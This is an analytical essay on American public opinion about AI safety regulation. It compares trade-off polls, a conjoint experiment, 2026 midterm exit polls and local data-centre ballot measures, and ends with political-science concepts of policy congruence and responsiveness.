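People who support a safety rule in a poll because it sounds sensible might change their minds if the rule required giving up something else they value. Pollsters usually address this with trade-off questions, which make respondents choose between two good things, such as safety rules and speed. Because respondents can't choose both, acquiescence (the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes) can't inflate support for both.

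### Making people choose

Gallup asked a trade-off question in April and May 2025, together with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine per cent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11 per cent were unsure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among both Republicans and independents.

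A Harris poll reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) offered a similar choice in different words. In it, 77 per cent wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23 per cent preferred speed, even if it meant mistakes. The question was about how companies should behave, so a person could give the cautious answer and still oppose every law on the subject.

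In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI to manage potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 favoured the careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement. Support for caution was much weaker in a September 2025 online poll of 2,000 adults by Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. Its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 54 per cent chose more government oversight even if it meant slower progress, 23 per cent chose faster progress with less oversight, and 23 per cent were unsure. The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-leaning think tank, found 67 per cent for caution and 15 per cent for speed.

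The cautious share therefore ranges from 54 to 80 per cent. Some of that spread comes from differences in how many people were undecided, and excluding them shows roughly how much. Without them, Gallup's cautious share rises from 80 to about 90 per cent (80 out of the 89 per cent who took a side).

| Source (per cent) | Caution | Speed | Unsure | Caution among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
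| Vigers and Lall, for Gallup | 80 | 9 | 11 | 90 |
| Searchlight Institute | 67 | 15 | 18 | 82 |
| Balara, for Fox News | about 80 | about 20 | almost none | about 80 |
| Axios | 77 | 23 | none | 77 |
| Demand Progress | 54 | 23 | 23 | 70 |

If undecided respondents had split like everyone else, the gap between the highest and lowest figures would fall from 26 points to 20, so they account for only a small part of it. That assumption may be wrong. If all of them had chosen speed, caution would still have won in all five polls, though by only 54 to 46 in the Demand Progress poll.

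### Why the figures differ

Fox had almost no undecided voters because its poll made it hard to answer "don't know". In the published questions and results of a later poll (Fox News, 2026), "don't know" appears in brackets, which means interviewers recorded it only if respondents volunteered it. On several questions, interviewers also pressed undecided respondents with "Well, if you had to pick". Demand Progress listed "unsure" as an answer, and nearly a quarter of respondents chose it. Fox's 8 in 10 probably includes people who had hardly thought about AI before the call.

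How a poll describes the cautious option matters more. Demand Progress called it "more government oversight", and many Americans who want rules don't want the government to write them. In Gallup's survey, 97 per cent of respondents agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, but only 54 per cent said the government should create rules for private companies. About as many (53 per cent) said companies should work together on a shared set. Seventy-two per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, and 48 per cent wanted the government to do so.

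Gallup's wording favored the cautious answer in two ways. It combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about stolen bank details had a reason to choose the rules. It also referred to "maintaining" rules, which made the cautious answer sound like keeping things as they were. But Trump had already revoked Biden's order by then, and little federal regulation of frontier AI remained.

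The alternative on offer can change a result even more. The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for slower and more careful development, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels in June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows that 63 per cent chose a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation, which 17 per cent chose. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 per cent chose the ban, described in almost the same words, and 66 per cent chose the standards. Reporting only the 63 per cent figure would be accurate but quite misleading, because support for the ban was two-thirds lower when voters could choose a milder rule.

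In an earlier Institute poll, in January 2025, respondents preferred a ban to no regulation by 48 per cent to 18, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Support for the ban has since risen by 15 points, mostly because fewer people are unsure. Among people who chose either option, it rose only from 73 to 79 per cent.

Sponsors affect results mainly by deciding what to ask. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Republican voters how the government should approach risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41 per cent said the government must approve systems as safe before release, and 9 per cent chose "neither". Respondents who favoured light regulation could only choose "neither". *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll commissioned by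 a coalition of musicians, actors and writers, whose members have jobs and copyrights at stake.

Sponsors also write the headings for their polls, and these can overstate the results. The AI Policy Institute put "every oversight measure tested clears 65%" above a chart of Republican answers, but its *AI Toplines* (2026) lists two measures below that level, required government review (62 per cent) and government-led standards (61 per cent). The exaggeration was small, and both measures still had comfortable majorities.

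But the sponsors' interests don't explain the spread in the trade-off results. Demand Progress wanted more oversight, and its questionnaire wasn't neutral. One question asked whether people could use AI dangerously, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". It comes before the trade-off question in the published list, and if respondents saw them in that order, it should have pushed them towards oversight. Demand Progress still got the lowest figure of the five, while Gallup, whose partner's purpose is to keep America competitive, got the highest.

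### Wanting to lead and wanting rules

Most Americans share the administration's goal. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 85 per cent agreed that a global competition was already under way. Only 12 per cent thought the country was moving ahead, while 22 per cent thought it was falling behind. Gallup also found that 80 per cent preferred rules to speed. If everyone was asked about both the lead and rules, at least 59 per cent of adults must have wanted the lead and also preferred rules to speed.

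RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) appears to contradict Gallup's finding. RAND, a research organisation that works largely on defence, asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 per cent gave at least a 6 and 37 per cent gave a 10. RAND judged the public and the policy to be "in sync". That is fair with regard to the goal, but the two questions RAND reported on were about how much people valued leadership or feared a Chinese lead, not what they would give up. The strength of support also depends on the scale used, since only 43 per cent called American leadership extremely or very important in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

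In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 81 per cent of respondents put safety before innovation, and 69 per cent agreed that it is important to stay ahead of China. Bloomberg's report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), pointed out that these answers don't show whether people would put safety or staying ahead of China first.

Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Most preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead in AI. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, but Swartz does not claim that a majority did. He does claim a Republican majority for a survey in March 2025, in which the stated downside was that American companies would become less competitive globally. Because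 the wording changed, it is impossible to tell whether Republicans moved towards the administration over that year or object more to losing to China than to losing some business.

Support for caution also varied with the wording in the AI Policy Institute's 2024 survey, which TIME reported. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Another question offered a more ambitious form of caution, in which the United States would use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 50 per cent chose that option, while 23 per cent chose outpacing China.

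Fox's two polls hint at how naming China affects answers. In May 2026 Fox asked whether regulation should give priority to protecting the public interest or to promoting innovation. Balara reported that 80 per cent chose the public interest and 19 per cent innovation, almost the same split as in December, when the question mentioned China. But the age pattern reversed. In December, voters under 30 were more inclined to caution than those over 65, while in May 88 per cent of the oldest group and 66 per cent of the youngest chose to protect the public. Mentioning China may draw older voters towards speed, but this is a guess that an experiment could test, because the two questions also differed in other ways and Fox asked them five months apart of different people.

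Some respondents may not believe in the trade-off. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that a country can both compete in AI and regulate it, as China has. Beijing began to regulate AI seriously in 2021 and introduced broad rules on generative AI in 2023, mainly to control the models' output. Carnegie doesn't credit those rules for China's progress, but they evidently didn't prevent it. Respondents who share this view might choose safety rules in a poll because they expect the rules to do little harm to American competitiveness, and they might change their answer if an official convinced them otherwise.

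Gallup and its partner surveyed 3,152 adults for a new edition in June 2026. *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that 68 per cent called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60 per cent a year earlier. Trust in AI was still low, and people had become less optimistic about its effect on jobs and the economy. Gallup's summary has no new figure for the choice between rules and speed, so the 80 per cent figure still predates the Action Plan and the security incidents of 2026.

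### Hearing the other side first

A one-sentence question leaves little room for the case against regulation. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented that case more fully in a survey of 1,202 adults, conducted from 30 July to 7 August 2025, starting a week after the White House released the Action Plan. Respondents read a briefing on each proposal and judged how convincing they found arguments for and against it before giving their own view (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Experts from both sides had reviewed the text to make sure that it was accurate and that the arguments were the strongest available.

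Large majorities supported all five domestic proposals after considering arguments for and against them. On the proposals for AI that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment, between 77 and 84 per cent of respondents found the arguments in favour convincing, and between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation.

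| Proposal (per cent in favour) | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before AI may make life-changing decisions | 81 | 79 | 84 | 81 |
| Government audits of such AI once in use | 77 | 78 | 82 | 78 |
| Disclosure of training data to the government on request | 72 | 74 | 77 | 76 |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84 | 80 | 83 | 78 |
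| Labels on all publicly shared deepfakes | 83 | 80 | 83 | 81 |

Republicans supported every proposal at least as strongly as Democrats did, days after a Republican White House had argued against such rules. The question on a sixth proposal, an international treaty banning weapons that fire without human control, came closest to testing support against the race argument. Respondents read that if America and its allies restrained themselves, their enemies could gain the upper hand. Seventy-four per cent still supported the treaty, down from 81 per cent in 2024, the largest fall among the proposals.

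This is good evidence that support persists after people hear the objections. It is weaker evidence of how much the objections change people's views, because the study had no comparison group that answered without reading the arguments. The sample came from opt-in panels, and people willing to read several briefings on AI policy may be unusually conscientious. The five domestic proposals concern biased decisions and faked videos, not catastrophic risk.

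The AI Policy Institute polled voters on AI proposals and included short arguments against them. It told voters that opponents of a formal safety review for advanced models feared red tape, slower innovation and too much government control over AI products. Sixty-five per cent supported the review and 19 per cent opposed it, with similar support among Republicans (66 per cent) and Democrats (64 per cent). Support was lowest for working with other countries on shared safety standards, at 55 per cent to 26 per cent overall and 49 to 33 among Republicans. The arguments against that proposal included China developing AI "without restrictions". This may have reduced support, but so may the idea of working with other countries.

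The Institute also asked directly about what Trump changed in 2025. Given a choice between voluntary government testing of the most advanced models and a requirement to submit them before release, 65 per cent of voters preferred the requirement and 22 per cent preferred voluntary testing. Republicans favoured the requirement by 62 to 24 per cent. This result bears more closely on the dominance policy than any other in these polls. However, the Institute told voters only what each approach would involve, without mentioning a drawback or an opposing argument.

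### Safety as one feature among several

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment, which makes it harder for respondents to give the answer that sounds responsible. Respondents choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, and researchers estimate from many such choices how much each feature affects their choices. The experiment ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States.

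Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Before each group of three pairs, respondents read a short passage on the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

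Across all seven countries, proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation. That figure looks small next to Gallup's partly because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of the pairs, so those choices couldn't show a preference between safety and innovation. Dividing 12 by the remaining 0.57 gives a gap of about 21 points for pairs with different aims, which means people chose safety in roughly 60 per cent of them.

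Americans, Britons and Germans had some of the strongest preferences for safety. Americans also preferred rules from governments to rules from firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. The public looks less one-sided in these results than in Gallup's 80 to 9 split. People lean moderately towards safety, and other features of a proposal can outweigh that preference fairly often.

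Careless answers probably hide some of the preference. Lundgren and Tallberg checked whether people were reading properly by including a question about news sources that told them to ignore the question and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". In the United States, 43.5 per cent failed. People who choose without reading push every result towards an even split, and across the seven countries the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed. Respondents also chose whichever proposal came first 56 per cent of the time, although the random design stops this from favouring safety or innovation.

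The experiment provides little evidence about opinion on frontier AI. A worker could prefer safety because he dislikes software that tracks his breaks. Respondents also read only that a proposal had one aim or the other, not that safety would slow anything down or help China.

### Experiments on China and on party loyalty

To find out whether the race argument changes minds, researchers would have to show it to a random half of a sample and then ask everyone the same question about safety rules. To test the effect of party loyalty, they could tell a random half what Trump thinks. Few such experiments on AI exist, and none of those described below measures how either message affects support for testing frontier models.

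*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 Center for the Governance of AI report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes a survey in which all respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. One quoted a senior security official and urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

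Respondents then said whether they agreed that America should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that reduced its advantage. The article urging America to stay ahead did little to change either answer. Only the warning with Musk's quotation had much effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The race argument may be weak, or the article may have had nothing to add because the people who read no article had also just learned that a race was beginning. Many respondents saw no conflict between the two policies, and answers to one were almost unrelated to answers to the other (a correlation of -0.05).

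The evidence on party loyalty is thinner still. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, asked voters to rate quotations about AI, shown in random order and without the speakers' names. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must make moral discernment part of their work, and 44 per cent agreed with a hostile passage from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator. They agreed least with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI to develop quickly. The pope's statement commits people to very little, which must have raised agreement with it. Because voters didn't see the names, the results can't show whether Republican opinion would change if voters knew that Sacks or Trump was on the other side. Americans for Responsible Innovation named Trump in a survey question about making China accept American rules on AI,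 but didn't test a version without his name for comparison.

Changes over time suggest that party loyalty plays some part. In Harris's yearly ranking of company reputations, Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally favourably in 2024, but two years later Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats far less so (Washington Times, 2026). Pew found a similar gap opening in trust that companies would develop AI responsibly. Republicans may be taking their view from the president, but Democrats may also be reacting to seeing technology executives at the White House, and the trends can't separate these explanations. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a randomised study with fieldwork registered for August to 1 November 2026, has not posted results. It asks participants to reflect on an aspect of their identity, such as their economic position, and then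 divide $100 among four organisations, so its results won't show how a statement from Trump affects support for compulsory testing.

### How much of the objection survives

The easiest sceptical objection to answer is acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to agree or disagree with statements about controlling AI, between 82 and 86 per cent agreed. When it asked the same voters to choose between two approaches to overseeing AI, between 62 and 78 per cent chose the stricter one. The two sets of questions covered different issues, so the difference is only a rough measure of acquiescence, but it suggests that the agree-or-disagree format adds something like 10 or 20 points to support, which still leaves a majority.

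Lundgren and Tallberg gave respondents a short factual quiz, with questions about face recognition, deepfakes and the company Anthropic, and those who answered everything correctly were more supportive of regulating AI than the rest. This weakens another objection, that most respondents know too little about AI regulation for their answers to mean much, although they surely do know too little about the details. The quiz is better than the Future of Life Institute's because worried people have no advantage in it. But recognising a deepfake is very different from knowing what a safety test would cost a laboratory, and the public and most politicians probably know equally little about that.

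The vagueness of the word "safety" is a more serious problem. Gallup didn't ask which rules its 80 per cent had in mind. When the AI Policy Institute described standards that would stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control, 78 per cent of voters chose them, so defining safety as preventing catastrophe doesn't seem to put supporters off. But the alternative was to leave AI systems with no regulatory requirements, which only 8 per cent wanted. The narrower choice between required review (65 per cent) and voluntary review (22 per cent) is the better guide.

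None of these pollsters told respondents how long the delay would be. "More slowly" could mean that a company spends an extra month on tests, or that China has the most capable models for ten years, and a person might accept one and reject the other. Pollsters in other fields specify amounts, asking for instance whether people would pay $5 or $50 more a month for cleaner electricity, to see how support changes with the amount. Nobody has yet done this for AI by asking different groups about delays of three months, a year and five years.

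## How much AI weighs in voting: issue rankings, exit polls and ballot measures

Most Americans favour rules on AI, and most still do when pollsters mention a downside. But elected officials can disregard that preference fairly safely if hardly anyone bases their vote on it. In a congressional election, a voter usually picks between two candidates, each with positions on taxes, immigration, health care and much else, and can't combine one candidate's tax policy with the other's AI policy.

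Suppose the 100,000 voters in a district split 65 to 22 for compulsory over voluntary testing of frontier models, as voters did in the AI Policy Institute's poll. If all of them voted on that question alone, a candidate who supported the requirement would win by 43,000 votes. If only 1 per cent voted on it and split the same way, supporting it would give the candidate a lead of 430 votes, less than half a percentage point. That could decide a very close race. But the 1 per cent may not split like everyone else, since people who work for AI companies or own shares in them have more reason than most to vote on it.

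Voters also need candidates who differ on AI. If both promise to be careful, or neither mentions AI, even a voter who cares about nothing else can't use the issue to choose between them. Many people may not have seen a useful choice in 2026, since more adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI than said they trusted either one.

### How pollsters measure salience

One method is to ask an open question. For decades, Gallup has asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country without offering a list, so the answers reflect what is already on their minds. The question can undercount concern about AI, because someone who fears that software will take their job may answer "jobs", and someone angry about a data centre may answer "electricity bills".

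Other pollsters ask people to pick their priorities from a list. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) describes surveys by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, that asked what the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7 per cent of Americans picked AI. Earlier that year, about ten times as many had told Quinnipiac that the government was doing too little to regulate AI, so most of them evidently had higher priorities.

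The share of respondents naming AI had risen to 16 per cent by September 2026, still far below inflation and the cost of living (60 per cent), jobs and the economy (44) and health care (38). These shares add up to more than 100, so respondents could name several issues.

The third method is to ask people, one issue at a time, how much each mattered to their vote. This was hardly possible for AI in 2025. After that November's state elections, Fortune (2025) noted that no exit polls had yet shown whether people had data centres in mind when they voted. Several pollsters asked a year later, and their results look very inconsistent.

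### The 2026 exit polls

AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote".

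Several other figures fall between these two. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) collects many of them, including a survey of 1,952 registered voters that OpenAI funded and TrueDot.ai ran just before the election. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cites an October NBC News poll.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Result (per cent) | Reported by |
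|---|---|---|---|
| TrueDot.ai, half the sample | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote | 57 "a lot" or "some" | Lundry |
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centres were in their vote for Congress | 56 crucial or major (23 crucial) | Lundry |
| AP Voter Poll | The importance of AI data centres | about 25 crucial | Lundry |
| Navigator, September | Priorities for the president and Congress | 16 named AI | Boudreau |
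| NBC, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3 named AI data centres | Reason |
| TrueDot.ai, whole sample | The most important issue in their vote | 3 named data centres | Lundry |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1 named AI | Mills |

About a quarter of voters answered "crucial" in both the AP Voter Poll and NBC's poll, so the two disagree less than NBC's 56 per cent suggests. The AP poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The agreement between CBS and NBC is weaker evidence than it seems, because their figures may come from the same interviews. The big television networks have shared one exit poll in past elections.

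Most of the remaining gap comes from how many issues a person could choose. In NBC's exit poll, 90 per cent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 per cent the cost of living, 74 per cent the war in Iran, 73 per cent immigration enforcement and 56 per cent AI and data centres. Voters could give that rating to every issue, and the shares add up to 382 per cent, so the average voter gave it to nearly four of the five. TrueDot.ai asked for the single most important of 15 issues, so anyone who chose data centres could not also choose prices or health care. Data centres got 3 per cent and came 14th, whereas an equal split would have given each issue nearly 7 per cent.

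The results from CBS and Cygnal can both be right. An Ohio voter who is furious about prices, dislikes the war and resents the data centre planned outside her town could honestly tell one interviewer that data centres were a major factor in her vote and another that prices decided it. The pollsters also asked about different things. NBC combined AI with data centres, while Cygnal's figure is for AI, so a person who likes chatbots but resents a nearby data centre might count only in NBC's figure.

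The wording of "factor" questions also inflates the answers. TrueDot.ai randomly split its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent chose "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33 per cent said data centres had influenced their vote. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 or 5 points between halves of that size, so nearly all of the 24-point gap must come from the wording.

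OpenAI needs data centres and stood to benefit from a low figure. But TrueDot.ai published both results, and the random split keeps the comparison between them fair, regardless of who paid. If the question in NBC's exit poll inflated its figure in the same proportion, about a third of voters would have counted AI and data centres as a factor. That is a guess, since the two questions differed, but it would be better founded than either 56% or 1%.

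Even a third overstates how many votes the issue changed. A lifelong Democrat who sincerely calls data centres crucial may have been certain to vote Democratic anyway. CBS found that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one in their community and still voted Republican. To find out how many votes changed, a pollster would have to follow the same people over time, or compare districts where the candidates disagreed about data centres with similar districts where they agreed.

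### The local ballot measures

A ballot measure lets people vote on one issue without weighing it against others, such as grocery prices. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counts 41 local contests on data centres held on 3 November. The side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have permitted or supported them.

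The 27 included five full bans, 12 partial bans (some only on large facilities) and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. The 13 included seven advisory votes and four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres. Six local votes earlier in the year had all gone against data centres too.

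Lundry uses a broader count of 47 measures, with Harwood again the only exception. The restrictive side took 73 per cent of the roughly 260,000 votes cast across them. Wilmington voters still voted to overturn all four rezonings, by about 80 per cent, after the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

These places weren't a representative sample of the country. A measure usually reaches the ballot where somebody has proposed a data centre or where opponents have organised, and 21 of the contests were in Ohio. But wider polls also show opposition to data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that in May seven in ten adults nationally opposed a data centre in their area, including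 48 per cent of all adults who were strongly opposed. Lundry's breakdown of the CBS exit poll by party shows that 87 per cent of Democrats, 78 per cent of independents and 62 per cent of Republicans were opposed.

Opposition to local data centres also grew quickly. Navigator found that 32 per cent of Americans opposed one in their community in December 2025 and 58 per cent did in September 2026. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), opposition to one within three miles of home rose from 28 per cent in January to half in October. The levels differ because the pollsters asked different questions, but both recorded a rise of more than 20 points in under a year, much faster than any change in general views of AI over the same period.

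Support for restrictions varied with the type of measure. By Lundry's averages, the restrictive side won 81 per cent of the vote in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres and 79 per cent in votes on a specific project. It won only 51 per cent in five votes on procedures that never mentioned data centres, such as adopting township zoning. Five small contests can't prove much, and some rural voters dislike zoning whatever it is for. But a testing requirement for frontier models is also a procedure, and it has no visible local effect, so landslides against a 200-acre building site are a poor guide to how people would vote on it.

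### Opposition to data centres and fear of AI

These votes conflict with the dominance policy, because that policy includes large-scale building. Whether they also conflict with the administration's position on catastrophic risk depends on why people voted as they did.

People's concerns about data centres are mostly local. In Navigator's September survey, the biggest concern was that data centres would use too much energy and raise utility costs (44 per cent), followed by the use of scarce water (38 per cent). TrueDot.ai found that higher electricity bills were the top concern (23 per cent), followed by AI harms and strain on the grid (15 per cent each) and water (13 per cent). "AI harms" could include anything from lost jobs to extinction, so the share thinking of catastrophe was probably smaller than 15 per cent. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026),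 from Harvard's Salata Institute, a climate institute, reports that people's views of a nearby data centre depended most on whether they expected it to make the community a better place to live. This finding puts less emphasis on bills, but it also reflects a local concern.

People who oppose data centres because they fear an AI system escaping human control should oppose them everywhere, since such a system would be no safer in another state. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, according to Lundry, respondents split 40 to 40 on data centres nationally, but 52 per cent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 per cent opposed them in their own town. So at least 25 per cent of these voters opposed a data centre in their town without opposing data centres nationally.

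Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55 per cent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, against 27 per cent who favoured a pause. Yet only 29 per cent of the same group would support a data centre within 10 miles of home, and 40 per cent would oppose one. Annenberg's surveys found a similar split, with opposition to local data centres jumping while views of AI itself hardly moved.

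Some evidence suggests that unease about AI does contribute to opposition to data centres. Navigator found that favourable views of AI fell from 49 to 42 per cent between December and September, and unfavourable views rose from 41 to 51 per cent, while opposition to data centres was growing. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, argued that wider anxieties about AI had influenced how people saw data centres, though he didn't dismiss their objections about bills and water. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Telling participants that data centres run services such as Netflix did little to persuade some of them, who replied that those services already worked well enough.

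Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard anger that the world seemed to be slipping out of people's control, and fear among young union members about the careers they were starting. These concerns go beyond electricity bills, but they are mostly about work and power over one's own life, and they aren't evidence that voters had bioweapons or rogue AI in mind.

*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) describes Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan who wanted a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. He called AI the most important issue in the election, but explicitly tied it to jobs and affordability.

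Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of support for AI safety rules because the motives differ. A company could satisfy many opponents by paying for its own power supply, recycling its water and building farther from houses, and it would then be free to train a frontier model there without testing it. Someone worried about catastrophe would have gained nothing except perhaps some delay. Still, a town that bans data centres slows AI development a little, whatever its reasons.

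### Whether AI helped the Democrats win

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and some observers credited opposition to data centres. The Conversation's *Backlash against data centers helped Democrats win the midterms* (2026) called the elections a "stunning rebuke" to the AI industry. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took a hard line on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio by about five points after advertisements called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio".

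Those victories are consistent with both a data-centre backlash and a national swing that would have elected the same people anyway. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* put Democrats 11 points ahead among likely voters in July and Trump's approval at 39 per cent. PBS News reported that about 4 in 10 voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the economic issues that had helped Trump in 2024 hurt his party in 2026. Bonatesta reported Democratic gains in 54 state legislative chambers across 33 states and, as of two days after the election, no Republican gains in any chamber, a swing so wide that opposition to particular building projects is hard to credit as the explanation.

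Campaign advertising is a more direct test of whether the issue won seats. Reason reports that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine suggests that Democrats gained little from opposing data centres because candidates of both parties had turned against them. Democrats in difficult seats may also have been more likely to try the message, which would make it look less effective than it was.

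Advocates and sceptics of regulation drew different lessons from the result. Alan Butler, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for privacy and limits on technology companies, called it a resounding victory, according to EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026). The article quoted there said tech critics saw proof of public distrust in Democratic wins that came despite huge donations to Republicans from Elon Musk and other technology leaders. Nick Penniman of the reform group Issue One, speaking on the same panel as Persily, wanted comprehensive federal oversight, including an agency that could evaluate AI systems before release. Climate Power, a campaign group, publicised a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)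 reports. However, a party can have a large advantage on an issue that changes few votes, and distrust of Musk does not show that voters want AI models tested.

*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner and Huddleston, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, separates three subjects: AI's role in the election itself, the ballot questions and AI's part in voters' decisions, and the effect of the results on AI policy debates. This is more useful than a single verdict of victory or defeat, because the answers can differ. *Reason*, also libertarian, called it "silly" to attribute such a lopsided result to one issue, yet argued that voters who disliked data centres had punished Trump for praising them.

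The effect on policy could be large even if AI decided very few votes, because politicians act on what they think voters will do. According to Mamo, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who lost, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won, had both grown more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure, though he hadn't seen their private polling. Politicians won't necessarily shift in the same way on testing frontier models, because a governor can see a crowd at a zoning hearing but has no equivalent sign of how many voters would vote against him over safety testing.

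## What research on American government says about when policy follows majority opinion

Political scientists have spent decades measuring how often American policy matches what most people want. They have found that majorities often don't get the policies they want, so part of the gap between public opinion and federal policy on testing frontier AI models may need no explanation specific to AI.

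### Congruence and responsiveness

Congruence is agreement between a policy and what the majority wants, whatever caused it. Responsiveness is the degree to which policy moves when public opinion moves. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing many policies or many states, to see whether those with more public support are more likely to have the policy. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, gives the standard equation:

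Policy = α + β × Preferences + e

Here β is responsiveness, or how much the chance of a policy rises as support for it grows. The constant α reflects whether there is more or less of the policy than the public prefers, and e covers everything else. A government can have a high β and still adopt much less of a policy than the majority wants.

Suppose support for an AI testing law in six states is 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 per cent, and only the states above 70 per cent pass it. Policy follows opinion closely from state to state, yet four of the six majorities don't get the law they want. Policy can also match majority opinion without responding to it. A president might cancel a rule because he dislikes it, and would have done so regardless of the polls. His policy is still congruent with majority opinion if most voters dislike the rule too.

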